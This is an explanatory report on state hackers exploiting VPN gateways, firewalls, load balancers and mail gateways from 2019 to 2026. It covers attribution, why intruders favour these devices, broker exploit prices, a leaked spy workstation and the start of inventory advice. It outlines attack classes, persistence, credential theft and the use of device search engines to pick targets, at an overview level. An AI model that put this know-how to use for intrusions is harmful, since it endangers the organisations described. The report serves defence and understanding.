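# State exploitation of VPNs, firewalls and other network edge appliances, and how to defend against it

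## What edge appliances are and how state intruders came to exploit them

An edge appliance is a device or virtual machine, sold as a closed product, that sits between an organisation's internal network and the internet. Common kinds are VPN gateways, firewalls, load balancers and mail gateways. They are meant to let in staff and legitimate traffic and keep everyone else out. Since about 2019, state intruders, meaning hacking groups that governments or researchers judge to work for a state, have used flaws in these devices to break into defence firms, technology firms and government agencies. Of the break-ins they have traced, governments and researchers link most to China.

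"Closed" means that customers can configure the appliance but usually cannot inspect its files or install software on it. The appliance is a fairly ordinary computer inside, with a cut-down Linux or BSD operating system, a web server and a good deal of code that the maker took from open-source projects. ThreatRoundup's *Your Firewall’s Worst Bugs Aren’t Even Its Vendor’s Code* (2026) relays a count by the security firm Eclypsium of flaws in this borrowed code. Between mid-October and mid-November 2026, makers of network equipment issued 38 advisories fixing flaws from the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, the US cybersecurity agency CISA's list of flaws that attackers are known to have used. In 33 of the 38, the flaw was in a bundled component.

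### One remote login

When an engineer at home needs a file from a server on the company's internal network, the engineer's laptop first connects to the public address of the company's VPN (virtual private network) gateway, the appliance through which remote staff log in over an encrypted connection. In the design known as an SSL VPN, the laptop reaches a web server on the appliance. That server has to answer anyone, because before login an engineer's request looks like a stranger's. The code that reads the request, sends back a login page and processes the reply runs before any password check, so every computer on the internet can reach a flaw in it. On gateways from the Israeli maker Check Point, the login page is called the Mobile Access portal and runs on PHP, a programming language for web pages. Industrial Cyber Brief's *From VPN portal to wiped hypervisor* (2026) reports that flaws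 in PHP itself let intruders in through the portal in October 2026.

The engineer types a user name, a password and perhaps a code from a phone. The laptop encrypts them and the gateway decrypts them, so the gateway's memory briefly holds the password in readable form. In most companies the gateway then checks the password against the company directory, typically Microsoft's Active Directory, which holds every employee's account and access rights. The gateway often logs in to the directory with its own account for this check. *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025), a report by Google's investigators on suspected Chinese espionage, gives these lookups as an example of an innocent login from an appliance to a Windows server. Such logins should otherwise be rare.

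If the password is right, the gateway issues a session token, a secret that shows the user has logged in, so the gateway does not ask for the password again. Anyone who copies the token can often skip both the password and the phone code. The gateway also gives the laptop an address on the internal network, decrypts the laptop's traffic and forwards it to the file server. The request reaches the file server from the company's own equipment, and the internal rules often let it through.

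An intruder who controls the gateway can collect passwords as staff type them, use the gateway's directory account, copy live tokens and enter the internal network by the same route as staff. According to the security company TrendAI, the intruder can also view traffic going in and out and use the gateway to relay attacks on other organisations.

Administrators configure the appliance through a separate login page or service called the management interface. On many appliances, this interface is reachable from the whole internet, though it doesn't need to be. An intruder who exploits a flaw in it can take control of the device without going through the staff login.

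### Firewalls, load balancers and mail gateways

A firewall checks each connection that crosses the network boundary against a list of rules and drops what the rules forbid. A device that did only this would offer a stranger little to attack, but many modern firewalls are also VPN gateways, some decrypt traffic to inspect it, and some run their own login pages. In May 2026, Palo Alto Networks disclosed a flaw in one such page, its User-ID Authentication Portal. SecurityWeek's *Palo Alto Zero-Day Exploited in Campaign Bearing Hallmarks of Chinese State Hacking* reported that the flaw let strangers run programs with full control of the firewall.

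A load balancer spreads incoming requests over several servers so that none is overloaded. Citrix NetScaler and F5 BIG-IP are the best-known products. The balancer usually decrypts requests before passing them on, so it holds the private keys of the websites behind it, and users' session tokens pass through its memory. Many organisations also use NetScaler as their remote-access gateway, in which case everything described in the example of the engineer's login applies to it too.

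Mail gateways receive each message before the organisation's mail server does and open its attachments to check for spam and malware. A stranger can reach the code that scans attachments just by sending an email. From October 2022, intruders exploited a flaw in this part of Barracuda's Email Security Gateway.

Cisco's SD-WAN (software-defined wide-area network) systems are closely related to these devices. An SD-WAN connects a company's offices over whatever links are available, and its central controller sets how traffic flows between them. An intruder who takes over the controller can redirect traffic across the whole network.

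### From a flaw to a foothold

*Look What You Made Us Patch*, Google's annual review of zero-day attacks (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), defines a zero-day as a flaw that someone exploited before a patch was publicly available. Once the maker releases a patch, the flaw becomes a known flaw, or n-day, and is useful only against owners who have not installed the patch. Often, a single group quietly exploits a flaw as a zero-day, the maker finds out and issues a patch, and other groups then rush to attack owners who have not yet installed it. Once a product reaches its end of support, its maker stops issuing security patches, so the product stays open to every flaw found later.

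The flaws most useful to intruders let them run their own programs on a device over the network, which is called remote code execution. Sometimes the first flaw gives them only the web server's limited rights, and they need another to become root, the account with full control. That happened with PHP2Shell, a pair of PHP flaws that became public in October 2026. *PHP2Shell flaw exploited in chained attacks targeting unpatched Check Point gateways* (Jones, 2026) describes intruders who entered through PHP and then exploited a flaw in Check Point's own software to raise their privileges.

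Intruders who plan to stay need persistence, a way to keep their access through a reboot, a patch or a reset. In the espionage Yoder and colleagues investigated, the group changed the appliances' startup files so that its backdoor BRICKSTORM, a hidden program for getting back in, ran again after every reboot. Dwell time, the time between a break-in and its discovery, averaged 393 days in these cases.

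Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software records what programs do on laptops and servers and blocks suspicious behaviour. Charrier and colleagues note that most edge devices lack it, and they think their count of 14 edge-device zero-days in 2025 is probably too low for that reason.

### How researchers attribute an intrusion

*Navigating the Trade-Offs of Cyber Attribution* (Collier and Ronis, 2023) describes three tiers of attribution as practised at Mandiant, the incident-response company that Google owns. Analysts first group related traces, such as internet addresses or domains that turn up in several break-ins. They then use the group to build a profile of the intruders' skill, habits and apparent aims. The last tier is naming an identity or a sponsor, which analysts often never reach. A company can usually block an intruder without knowing who the sponsor is.

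Analysts assign labels such as UNC5221 early in this process. UNC stands for "uncategorized", and the number marks a cluster of activity that Google's analysts have not yet tied to an established group. Mandiant called the 2020 SolarWinds attackers UNC2452 and many months later merged that cluster into APT29, a Russian group. Collier and Ronis also separate confidence from specificity, since analysts may be very sure that the Russian state sponsored an operation but much less sure which Russian group ran it.

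Companies use their own scales to grade their certainty about attribution. Google Threat Intelligence's *Suspected Attribution* uses "suspected" for high or moderate confidence in a link to a known group, and "possible" for low confidence. Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, scores each piece of evidence for reliability and credibility, and sorts activity into clusters, temporary groups and formally named actors.

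In the PHP2Shell attacks, the security firm Dream recovered one intruder's files and blamed a Chinese actor. Greig (2026), in *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge*, reports that Dream based this on Chinese-language material, a Chinese search engine for internet-facing devices, and the Chinese AI models DeepSeek and Kimi. This is weak evidence on its own, since anyone can use those tools, and the intruder had also installed Claude Code, an American product. The choice of targets is stronger evidence. The intruder started from about 19,000 firewalls, kept only those in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea, and concentrated on two that appeared to belong to a US government-affiliated environment. CISA declined to comment on Dream's report.

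The evidence about who hacked the Check Point gateways is conflicting. IntelFusions' *Check Point gateway hack ends in wiper attacks on Israel* (2026) notes that the tools overlap with those of a Chinese espionage group, yet the intruders wiped a server at an Israeli organisation and left a political note. Spies rarely do either. Check Point's researchers found no basis for a confident attribution, and I can't draw a firmer conclusion from the public evidence.

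Each company gives its own name to the cluster of intrusions it can see, so one group ends up with several names. Hive Pro's *BRICKSTORM Malware Quietly Builds the Perfect Hideout in US Networks* lists UTA0178 and Red Dev 61 as other names for UNC5221. MITRE, a US research organisation that keeps a public catalogue of hacking groups, warns that the definitions behind such names may only partly overlap. In July 2026 Google introduced a simpler scheme, in which the names of Chinese groups end in "Castle", Iranian ones in "Ion" and Russian ones in "Relic". Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Updated Cyber Threat Actor Naming System* (2026) says that exact matches with other companies' groups are still rarely possible, because no two organisations see the same intrusions.

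Security companies disagree about which activity belongs to UNC5221, the cluster behind several campaigns against VPN gateways from the US maker Ivanti. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hackers Use 'BRICKSTORM' Backdoor to Breach US Firms* reports that companies other than Google equate it with Silk Typhoon, Microsoft's name for a Chinese group. Google does not currently treat them as the same. In March 2025 US prosecutors charged two Chinese nationals whom they placed in the group that companies call Silk Typhoon. Anyone who equates the labels can connect those charges with the Ivanti campaigns, but the connection does not follow on Google's view. TrendAI also assigns to UNC5221 some incidents that others blamed on Kimsuky, a North Korean group.

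Knowing which flaw was exploited does not identify the intruder either. Mandiant divided the exploitation of one Palo Alto Networks flaw in 2024 into three campaigns by different actors.

### The campaigns from 2019 to 2026

In the table, "unnamed" means the maker or the investigators suspected a state but did not publicly name one. The dates refer to the known activity, which often began well before anyone noticed it.

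| Dates | Appliance | Victims | Defence or technology firms | Suspected state | Source of the attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2020 | Pulse Secure VPN gateways | Government agencies, vaccine researchers, IT companies | Technology | China, Iran, Russia | Governments |
| 2019–2020 | Citrix NetScaler | Government agencies, vaccine researchers, companies in many sectors | Both | China, Iran, Russia | Governments and companies |
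| 2020–2021 | Pulse Secure VPN gateways | US and European agencies, defence companies, banks | Defence | China | Companies |
| 2022–2023 | Fortinet firewalls | Dutch defence ministry, Western governments, defence industry | Defence | China | Dutch government |
| 2022–2023 | Barracuda mail gateways | Government agencies, technology and telecoms companies | Technology | China | Companies, then the FBI |
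| 2023–2024 | Ivanti VPN gateways | Governments, defence contractors, technology and telecoms companies | Both | China | Companies |
| 2023–2025 | Cisco ASA firewalls | Government networks | None reported | Unnamed | Cisco, which named no country |
| 2024–2025 | Ivanti VPN gateways | Telecoms, government, defence and technology in at least 12 countries | Both | China | Companies, including TrendAI |
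| 2025 | Citrix NetScaler | Critical organisations in the Netherlands, among others | Not public | China | TrendAI |
| 2025 | Appliances of several makers (BRICKSTORM) | US law firms, software and technology companies | Technology | China | Yoder and colleagues, then governments |
| 2025 | F5, maker of BIG-IP | F5 itself, which lost source code | Technology | Unnamed | F5, which named no country |
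| 2025–2026 | Fortinet firewalls | Not public | Not public | China | TrendAI |
| 2023–2026 | Cisco SD-WAN | US federal networks, among others | None reported | Unnamed | Nobody |
| 2026 | Palo Alto Networks firewalls (May disclosure) | Not public | Not public | China | Press reading of the evidence; the maker named no country |
| October 2026 | Palo Alto Networks firewalls (PHP2Shell) | US government-affiliated network, among others | None reported | China | Dream, a company |
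| October–November 2026 | Check Point gateways (PHP2Shell) | Israeli organisations, then others worldwide | Not public | Unclear | Nobody |

Some rows have much weaker evidence than others. For Cisco SD-WAN, AlgeriaTech's *A Three-Year Intrusion, One Month of Reckoning* reports that Cisco tracks the intruders as UAT-8616 and that six agencies from the Five Eyes countries issued a joint warning. The evidence that a state was responsible is largely the intruders' conduct. An outside researcher told CyberScoop that three years of undetected access looked more like state espionage than crime. Dream's report did not name the firewall maker. The name comes from press coverage, including *PHP2Shell Attacks Root Palo Alto Firewalls but Fail Against WordPress* (Arghire, 2026).

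### China, Iran and Russia in the record

The first wave of attacks followed public research. In August 2019, two researchers from the Taiwanese firm DEVCORE presented flaws in the SSL VPNs of Pulse Secure, Fortinet and Palo Alto Networks at the Black Hat security conference. The makers had already released patches, but many customers had not installed them, and attacks began within weeks.

Iranian groups were among the early attackers of edge appliances. The Israeli firm ClearSky reported in February 2020 that they had spent the previous months breaking into companies through known VPN flaws, sometimes within hours of a flaw becoming public. Their targets included IT, telecoms, oil, aviation and defence organisations in Israel and elsewhere. In September 2020 CISA and the FBI described an Iran-based group that had used flaws in Pulse Secure, Citrix and F5 products against US federal agencies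 and companies. Its members seemed to be contractors who also worked for their own profit, since one of them had offered access to victims' networks for sale on a hacker forum. In August 2024 the same agencies reported that the group was working with ransomware gangs for a share of the ransom, while also stealing data in ways that fitted the Iranian state's interests. By then it was also targeting Check Point and Palo Alto Networks devices.

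Russian intelligence has also been accused of targeting much the same flaws. In July 2020 the British, Canadian and US governments said APT29 was scanning for unpatched Citrix, Pulse Secure and Fortinet devices in a campaign against developers of COVID-19 vaccines. Later Russian activity has relied less on flaws. Amazon reported in December 2025 that a group it links to Russian military intelligence had turned to edge devices their owners had misconfigured, mostly in the energy sector.

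China-linked groups outnumber both. TrendAI lists ten major cases of edge-device exploitation from 2024 to early 2026, and attributes seven to China-aligned groups and the other three to multiple actors. Charrier and colleagues, who count zero-days in all kinds of product, attribute at least ten of those from 2025 to Chinese espionage groups, twice the number for 2024. They say these groups have been the most prolific state users of zero-days for nearly a decade. They also see separate Chinese groups exploiting the same flaws closer and closer to disclosure, and infer that the groups share exploits. TrendAI goes further and describes a coordinated ecosystem, though the shared tools and targets could also mean that several groups buy from the same suppliers.

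The Chinese government has denied responsibility for campaigns in the table, including the one against Pulse Secure in 2021. The record is also skewed, because most of the companies that compile it are American or sell mainly to customers in allied countries, and they see break-ins at those customers best. Western states have attacked these devices too. In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published tools for breaking into Cisco and Fortinet firewalls, and researchers traced the tools to the US National Security Agency. The lead of China-linked groups among intrusions against Western organisations is too large for this bias to explain, but the table cannot be used to rank all states.

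## Why state intruders choose these devices

Researchers give five main reasons why state intruders favour edge appliances. The devices run no EDR software and keep few logs, so intruders can hide on them. They have a privileged position in the network. They run old code with simple flaws, and their owners are slow to patch it. An exploit, a program that takes advantage of a flaw, also costs far less for an appliance than for a phone. Each explanation has some merit, but some are much stronger than others. How often intruders choose appliances is also less clear than many headlines suggest.

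### How often appliances are the way in

Charrier and colleagues at Google counted 90 zero-days that attackers exploited in 2025. Of these, 43 were in enterprise products (software and devices sold to organisations), including 21 in security and networking products. Edge devices accounted for 14 of the 90, or about one in six. According to TrendAI, the intelligence company Recorded Future found a similar share, with edge appliances accounting for 17% of all flaws under active exploitation in the first half of 2025.

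By that measure, appliances are a common target but not the leading one, since the operating systems of computers and phones had 39 zero-days. But edge and security devices accounted for just over half of the zero-day exploitation that Google attributed to state espionage groups. That share is based on small numbers, because Google can attribute only some of the 90, so a few more or fewer cases would change it noticeably.

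The American telecoms company Verizon publishes an annual study of data breaches with almost a hundred contributors, including police forces, insurers and forensic firms. In the 2025 edition, edge devices and VPNs made up 22% of the targets when intruders exploited a flaw, up from 3% a year earlier, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. The 22% is the edition's best-known figure, but several later articles attach it to the wrong year. It describes breaches between November 2023 and October 2024, because each edition covers the twelve months to the end of October of the previous year, according to Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026).

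The figure is also a share only of breaches that involved an exploited flaw. DomainTools (2025), one of the contributors, notes that these made up 20% of breaches in that edition, so the figure amounts to about 4% of all breaches.

The full 2026 edition, Verizon (2026), uses a different measure: network devices, a category that includes routers and firewalls, figured in 5% of the breaches where investigators knew which kind of equipment was affected. Verizon gives the previous year's figure as 1.5%, although the 2025 edition printed 0.3%. Between the two editions, Verizon moved some remote-access cases from its "server" category to its "network" category. The 1.5% looks like the old figure recalculated under the new rule. If it is, network devices' share of these breaches really did more than triple. Eclypsium (2026) instead attributes part of the rise from 1.5% to 5% to the category change.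 Verizon's wording allows both readings, but Verizon calls the rise significant after mentioning the change.

Other Verizon figures suggest a smaller role for these devices. VPNs were the route in about 16% of the breaches it classes as system intrusions, much the same as the year before, and that share includes intruders who logged in with stolen passwords. Intruders still attacked servers or deceived people far more often than they attacked network devices. However, Verizon's data mostly covers crime, and state-affiliated groups appeared in only about 15% of the breaches with an outside attacker.

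Mandiant's investigations are the best evidence that appliances are not the main way in. The flaws it most often saw intruders exploit in 2025 were in server software, namely SAP and Oracle business software and Microsoft's document-sharing product, SharePoint. This may be partly because criminals can attack many such servers in one campaign. Charrier and colleagues describe an extortion campaign in which intruders exploited Oracle's software from August 2025, weeks before a patch existed, then emailed executives at numerous organisations. Ranking flaws by number of cases gives such a campaign far more weight than a spy's break-in at three defence firms.

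Poor visibility may also hide appliance cases. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, Mandiant's annual summary, notes that organisations commonly keep logs for 90 days, while the BRICKSTORM intruders typically stayed for over a year. The record of the break-in is gone by the time anyone looks, and a case with no known entry point isn't counted towards any flaw. This bias probably makes appliances look less important than they are, though nobody can say by how much. The counts support the fairly narrow claim that state spies use a large share of their known zero-days on appliances, while intruders in general get in through servers at least as often.

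### No monitoring software and few logs

An appliance may record little about a break-in. Tenable's *Edge infrastructure under siege*, an August 2026 joint analysis with the security company SentinelOne, describes one of SentinelOne's cases, in which intruders took over a Fortinet firewall that had two exploitable flaws. The earliest malicious act in the surviving logs was the creation of a false administrator account. A few minutes later, someone logged in as a domain administrator, with control over the whole company directory, from an address that the firewall gives to VPN users. The investigators never established when the intruders first got in or which flaw they had exploited.

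Kutscher says that espionage groups, including the clusters UNC6201 and UNC5807, choose VPN gateways and routers because these usually lack EDR. The intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025 went undiscovered for a median of 14 days, but for espionage the median was 122 days. Spies try to stay hidden on any machine, and criminals often announce themselves with a ransom note, so the gap doesn't prove that appliances hide intruders better.

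TrendAI also argues that as companies put EDR on laptops and required a second login factor, attackers moved to valuable equipment that had neither. Some of the figures fit. Browsers accounted for less than 10% of zero-days in 2025, well down from 2021 and 2022, which Charrier and colleagues attribute partly to better browser defences. Attackers used email phishing to get into only 6% of the networks in Mandiant's cases. But zero-days in operating systems rose from 31 to 39 in a year, so attackers have not given up on laptops and phones but seem to have added appliances to their targets.

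Ransomware gangs also attack these devices, although hiding matters much less to them because they will reveal themselves anyway. Tenable lists twelve flaws that more than one kind of intruder exploited, counting China, Russia, North Korea, Iran and criminals as separate kinds. A China-linked group exploited one of these flaws, in Palo Alto Networks firewalls, as a zero-day, and the INC ransomware gang exploited it later. Tenable picked its flaws partly because many groups had adopted them, so some of this overlap comes from the selection. Still, a shared wish for secrecy is unlikely to explain why 29 different groups attacked Fortinet products. The lack of monitoring explains why spies stay on appliances for so long, but there must be another reason so many different intruders target them.

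### A privileged position

The most likely reason is what an intruder can reach from the device. As the example of an engineer's login showed, passwords and session tokens pass through a VPN gateway. In SentinelOne's cases, intruders used compromised devices to get into other systems. In one case, they exported a Fortinet firewall's configuration, which contained the password of the firewall's own directory account. They logged in with that account and within hours had added two computers of their own to the company's Windows network.

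Because these devices carry network traffic and lack monitoring, some intruders may not need to go further into the network. Network devices often have a built-in function for recording traffic, which administrators use to trace faults. Kutscher reports that spies use it to read sensitive data and unencrypted passwords in transit, without touching a server or laptop where EDR might detect them.

Consoles that manage many appliances can give access to several networks at once. Another intruder described by SentinelOne broke into a SonicWall console belonging to a company that runs IT for other businesses, and used its existing connections to enter several customers' networks. The purpose appears to have been advertising fraud. Spies and fraudsters can use the same kind of access, which helps explain why so many different groups compete for these devices.

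VPN gateways also differ from other equipment without EDR in their position on the network. An office printer often runs no security software either, but strangers can seldom reach it from the internet, and much less traffic passes through it. An internet-facing SharePoint server, however, is also reachable and well connected, and Mandiant lists such servers among the most exploited systems. Position therefore explains why exposed, trusted systems in general appeal to intruders, but the lack of monitoring better explains why spies in particular would prefer a gateway to a server.

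### Simple flaws in old code

Many of the flaws are elementary. Charrier and colleagues found that the security and networking products attackers exploited in 2025 commonly failed to check untrusted input before acting on it, or failed to check whether the sender had permission to make the request. Some flaws of the first kind let an intruder put into the input a command that the appliance then runs. Exploits for such flaws tend to work reliably, and they don't require the intruder to corrupt a program's memory precisely, which is harder.

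Appliances also have memory errors. In February 2025 Ivanti patched a buffer overflow in its Connect Secure VPN gateway. UNC5221 began exploiting it in mid-March, according to TrendAI's *Edge Under Siege*. In a buffer overflow, a program writes more data to a block of memory than the block can hold, and an intruder may be able to use the excess to take control. The hacker magazine Phrack explained the general technique in 1996.

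Other software contains old mistakes too, though. Verizon found that 89% of the organisations in its patching data had to deal with known exploited flaws caused by memory errors, across all kinds of software. Eclypsium's account of a speech by Pat Opet, head of security at JPMorganChase, is a stronger sign that appliances are worse. Half of the critical flaws that the bank addressed in a year were on devices at the edge of its network, and Opet blamed the outdated design of "these opaque devices". But this is only one bank, and a flaw is more likely to be rated critical when anyone on the internet can reach it. A fair comparison would also require researchers to search appliances and other products equally hard, and none of these counts accounts for that.

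Intruders keep returning to the same edge products through different flaws. Tenable calculates that they start exploiting a new flaw in Ivanti Connect Secure about every 13 months. It also compared its own list of important flaws with the list from SentinelOne's investigations. Only 17 of the 82 flaws appeared on both lists, but all seven makers of edge products on Tenable's list also appeared in SentinelOne's cases. Widespread use of a product would explain some of this pattern, since groups look hardest at what their targets own, but intruders could not keep returning unless there were more flaws to find.

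### Slow patching

Slow patching is the weakest of the five reasons for intruders to choose edge appliances over other products. Owners leave many appliances unpatched, but they leave other products unpatched more often. *Postcards From the Edge* (Fisher, 2025) cites Verizon's 2025 report, which found that organisations fixed 53% of the edge security device flaws in the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, against 38% of all flaws in the catalogue.

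Patching speed also makes no difference to the first victims of a zero-day, so slow patching does not explain why the first intruders chose the device. It does give more victims to groups that exploit known flaws. In the first half of 2026, TrendAI (2026) saw Earth Vetala, an Iran-aligned group, scanning for an Ivanti flaw within days of its disclosure.

### What exploits cost

Brokers buy zero-day exploits from the researchers who develop them and resell them to customers. Crowdfense, a broker based in the United Arab Emirates, publishes the prices it offers. Its current programme has a total budget of up to $30 million, according to SC Media's *Crowdfense expands exploit acquisition program*. The following entries come from its price list, as reproduced by TrendAI. A "full chain" combines all the exploits needed to take over a device, and "zero-click" means the victim doesn't have to do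 anything.

| What the exploit takes over | Crowdfense's price | Compared with a Cisco device |
|---|---|---|
| Juniper device | $75,000 | 0.75 times |
| Cisco, Fortinet, Citrix or SonicWall device | $100,000 | 1 |
| SharePoint, Exchange or SAP server | $250,000 | 2.5 times |
| Apache or Microsoft IIS web server | $500,000 | 5 times |
| Windows computer, zero-click full chain | $1 million | 10 times |
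| Chrome on a desktop computer, full chain | $1.5 million | 15 times |
| iPhone, zero-click full chain | $5–7 million | 50–70 times |

An iPhone chain therefore costs 50 to 70 times as much as remote code execution on a Cisco, Fortinet or Citrix device. In its own summary, TrendAI says edge exploits cost a third to a tenth as much as browser or phone exploits, but the gap in this list is much larger for iPhones and desktop Chrome. The prices aren't directly comparable, because a phone chain may need three or more separate flaws, whereas one can be enough for an appliance. If an iPhone chain used three, each flaw would still cost about 17 to 23 times as much as an appliance flaw.

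These are one broker's advertised prices, and nobody outside the trade knows what buyers actually pay. Crowdfense also lists products from F5 and from Ivanti, the maker that UNC5221 has attacked most persistently, but gives no prices for them.

TrendAI uses Ivanti's VPN gateway, which has about 33,000 installations, to show how cheap a campaign could be. If a group pays $100,000 for an exploit and breaks into 100 installations, about 0.3%, the exploit costs $1,000 per victim. The cost would be $10,000 each with ten victims and $100 each with a thousand. The group would have to use an iPhone exploit chain on 5,000 to 7,000 phones to bring its cost down to $1,000 per victim, and each phone would usually yield one person's data, while a gateway might give access to a whole company.

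The calculation includes only the cost of the exploit. It leaves out the staff who run the operation, the servers they rent and the work of reading what they steal, which may well cost more. It also counts all hundred victims equally, although a state may care about only five of them. TrendAI assumes that phishing the same organisations would cost more per success, but gives no figures.

Chinese groups may pay much less than Crowdfense's prices. The Nvwa Project, a Chinese buying programme that has since closed, offered the equivalent of $7,000 to $28,000 for remote code execution on an edge device. TrendAI also says that Chinese rules now require people to report flaws to the state within 24 or 48 hours, and infers that groups working for the state most likely get a steady supply this way. Charrier and colleagues note that the spies behind BRICKSTORM went after technology companies' source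 code and development documents, which could help them find new flaws in those companies' products without paying a broker.

TrendAI concludes that edge exploits are underpriced for the access they give, but the price comparison it relies on doesn't support that conclusion. It compares brokers' prices with the prizes at Pwn2Own, a contest where researchers break into devices and report the flaws to the makers. Brokers pay 20 to 40 times the prize for a phone exploit but, by TrendAI's calculation, only two to five times the prize for an edge device exploit. The edge devices in the comparison are home routers and storage boxes, because the contest doesn't include business firewalls. TrendAI's own figures, a broker price of $50,000 and prizes of $3,000 to $25,000, also give a range of about two to 17 times, not two to five.

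Exploits for these appliances are probably cheap because flaws are plentiful, as the stream of new ones in the same products suggests. Low demand seems a less likely explanation, since at least 29 groups have attacked Fortinet products, though most of them may find their own flaws and leave brokers with few customers. The flaws are probably plentiful because makers have neglected security. Charrier and colleagues describe how phone makers' improvements have forced attackers to combine more flaws to get the same access, which raises the cost of a phone exploit. If appliance makers had done the same, exploits for their products would presumably cost more. Prices are also low because an exploit used on hundreds of appliances is soon discovered and loses value once a patch is out.

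So the low price of these exploits is better understood as a result of simple flaws than as a separate reason for choosing appliances. A difference of $150,000 between a firewall exploit and a SharePoint exploit is unlikely to determine which one a national intelligence service uses. Governments also buy phone spyware from commercial suppliers, and in 2025 Google attributed more zero-days to those suppliers and their customers than to traditional state espionage groups. The buyers evidently think access to a particular person's phone is worth the price. But a low price does let a group use an exploit more freely. TrendAI argues that Chinese groups quickly used up Ivanti, Palo Alto Networks and Fortinet zero-days from 2024 to early 2026 because they could expect to replace them.

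AI may be changing how much effort it takes to exploit these appliances. TrendAI saw China-aligned groups using generative AI to improve exploits in the first half of 2026. But appliances won't necessarily become easier to exploit relative to other targets, since AI also finds flaws in well-defended products. Eclypsium notes that Anthropic's Claude Mythos model found 271 flaws in Firefox during testing with Mozilla, the browser's maker.

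### The leaked workstation

Most evidence about how intruders choose targets comes from their victims, but in 2025 some came from an intruder's own computer. Two hackers calling themselves Saber and cyb0rg broke into a virtual machine and a rented server that a spy was using against South Korea and Taiwan, and copied the contents around 10 June. They published their findings that August in Phrack as *APT Down* (Saber and cyb0rg, 2025) and released about 9 gigabytes of data, including some 20,000 entries of browser history.

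The operator had used FOFA, a Chinese search engine for internet-connected devices. According to TrendAI, the operator searched it extensively for Ivanti devices in South Korea and also looked for Fortinet firewalls in Taiwan. *Larva-25010*, an analysis by the South Korean security company AhnLab, adds that the operator scanned Japan for vulnerable Sophos products, and Taiwan for vulnerable Palo Alto Networks products and for JBoss server software. Combining a country of interest with a product they might be able to break into gave the operator a list of possible victims. The intruder whose files Dream recovered in 2026 worked in a similar way.

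This method suits devices that face the internet and reveal their make. A search engine can list every visible Ivanti gateway in South Korea in a few seconds, but not the laptops of the people who work behind them. The five usual explanations don't include this point directly, although it follows from the devices' exposure to the internet.

One of the operator's tools was an exploit for Ivanti gateways. Intel 471's *The Phrack leak* (2025) identifies the flaw as one that UNC5221 had exploited since mid-December 2024 and that Ivanti disclosed in January 2025. An archive containing the exploit has 20 December 2024 in its name. If that date is right, the operator had the exploit before the flaw was public. The exploit's instructions included the line "contact us if the exploit fails", so someone else probably wrote it and offered support. An operator with such a supplier doesn't need the skill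 to find a zero-day, and may not need the $100,000 to buy one.

Appliances were only part of the operator's work. The server held the logs of a phishing campaign against South Korea's military counterintelligence agency. Saber and cyb0rg think the operator got into the mobile phone company LG Uplus by first hacking a supplier of its password and login services. TrendAI found software on the machine for testing malware against particular EDR products. The operator's effort to evade monitoring gives some support to the idea that it makes ordinary computers harder to attack, but it also shows that the operator was still attacking them. TrendAI infers from the mixture of free and custom tools that the operator had limited resources and treated appliance exploits as expendable.

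The workstation's owner is still disputed. Saber and cyb0rg attributed it to Kimsuky, the North Korean group. They cited a system language set to Korean, web domains linked to earlier Kimsuky attacks, familiar South Korean targets, and working hours of about 9 a.m. to 5 p.m. Pyongyang time. But they had doubts, because the operator also translated Korean into Chinese and took the Chinese Dragon Boat holiday off. They cautiously concluded that the operator was Chinese but served the interests of both China and North Korea.

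Other analysts give less weight to the North Korean explanation. In *Detailed Analysis of Phrack's APT Down* (2025), S2W, another South Korean company, judges a direct link to Kimsuky unlikely. It found that the phishing servers overlapped with Kimsuky's but did not match its usual timing and set-up, and that the operator had used Baidu Cloud, a storage service that requires identity documents. AhnLab agrees that the operator's main language was Chinese but says the operator collaborated with Kimsuky. DomainTools' *Inside the Kimsuky Leak* describes a hybrid of North Korean and Chinese elements.

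TrendAI thinks the operator was aligned with China and copied North Korean methods to mislead investigators. Intel 471 makes a good objection to the claim of deception. The evidence comes from the operator's own machine, where they had little reason to stage anything because they didn't expect anyone to read it. The office hours fit either country, since nine to five in Pyongyang is eight to four in Beijing.

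The language evidence is strong, but it identifies the operator better than the employer. The interest in Taiwan is a better clue to the employer, because Intel 471 sees little reason for North Korea to spy there. Intel 471 considers it only slightly more likely that the operator served Chinese interests than North Korean ones, and does not rule out a contractor who worked for both.

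## Deciding which appliances to keep and which makers to trust

A spy can use a search engine to list a company's internet-facing appliances in seconds, so the company needs a list at least as good. It can then take management interfaces off the internet, remove devices that no longer get patches, and decide whether it still needs a VPN gateway. It makes sense to do this before organising any patching, because removing devices leaves fewer to patch.

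### Finding every appliance

A company can start by looking up its own internet addresses in a search engine such as Shodan or Censys and comparing the results with its purchase records, support contracts and cloud accounts. Devices that appear in only one of these places deserve a closer look. They may be test units that nobody switched off, or firewalls that came with an acquired business.

Virtual appliances are easy to overlook, since an engineer with a cloud account can start one in minutes without a purchase order. Intruders have taken over such machines on Amazon's cloud, according to AWS's *Amazon Threat Intelligence identifies Russian cyber threat group targeting Western critical infrastructure* (2025). A scan that tries only web ports will also miss gateways that use IPsec, the main alternative to an SSL VPN, because they normally answer on UDP ports 500 and 4500.

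The company should record when support ends for each device, as the US and British cyber agencies and the FBI advise in CISA's *Reducing the Attack Surface for End-of-Support Edge Devices* (2026). It also helps to note who is responsible for the device, which of its services strangers can reach, and which staff would be cut off without it.

An inventory saves the most time in an emergency. In October 2025, after the load-balancer maker F5 disclosed a theft of its source code, CISA ordered federal agencies to act on almost all F5 products. FedRAMP's *Responding to CISA Emergency Directive 26-01* (2025) passed the request on to companies that sell cloud services to the US government. Companies with no F5 devices could report that and do nothing more, but only if they knew what they owned.

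### Management interfaces and the Russian campaign

Organizations usually take management interfaces off the internet by putting them on a separate internal network that administrators reach through a single well-protected computer (a bastion host), which requires a second login factor. They should then check from outside the network that the interfaces no longer respond to connections. Since June 2023, a CISA directive has given US civilian agencies 14 days to take an exposed interface off the internet or put a separate access check in front of it.

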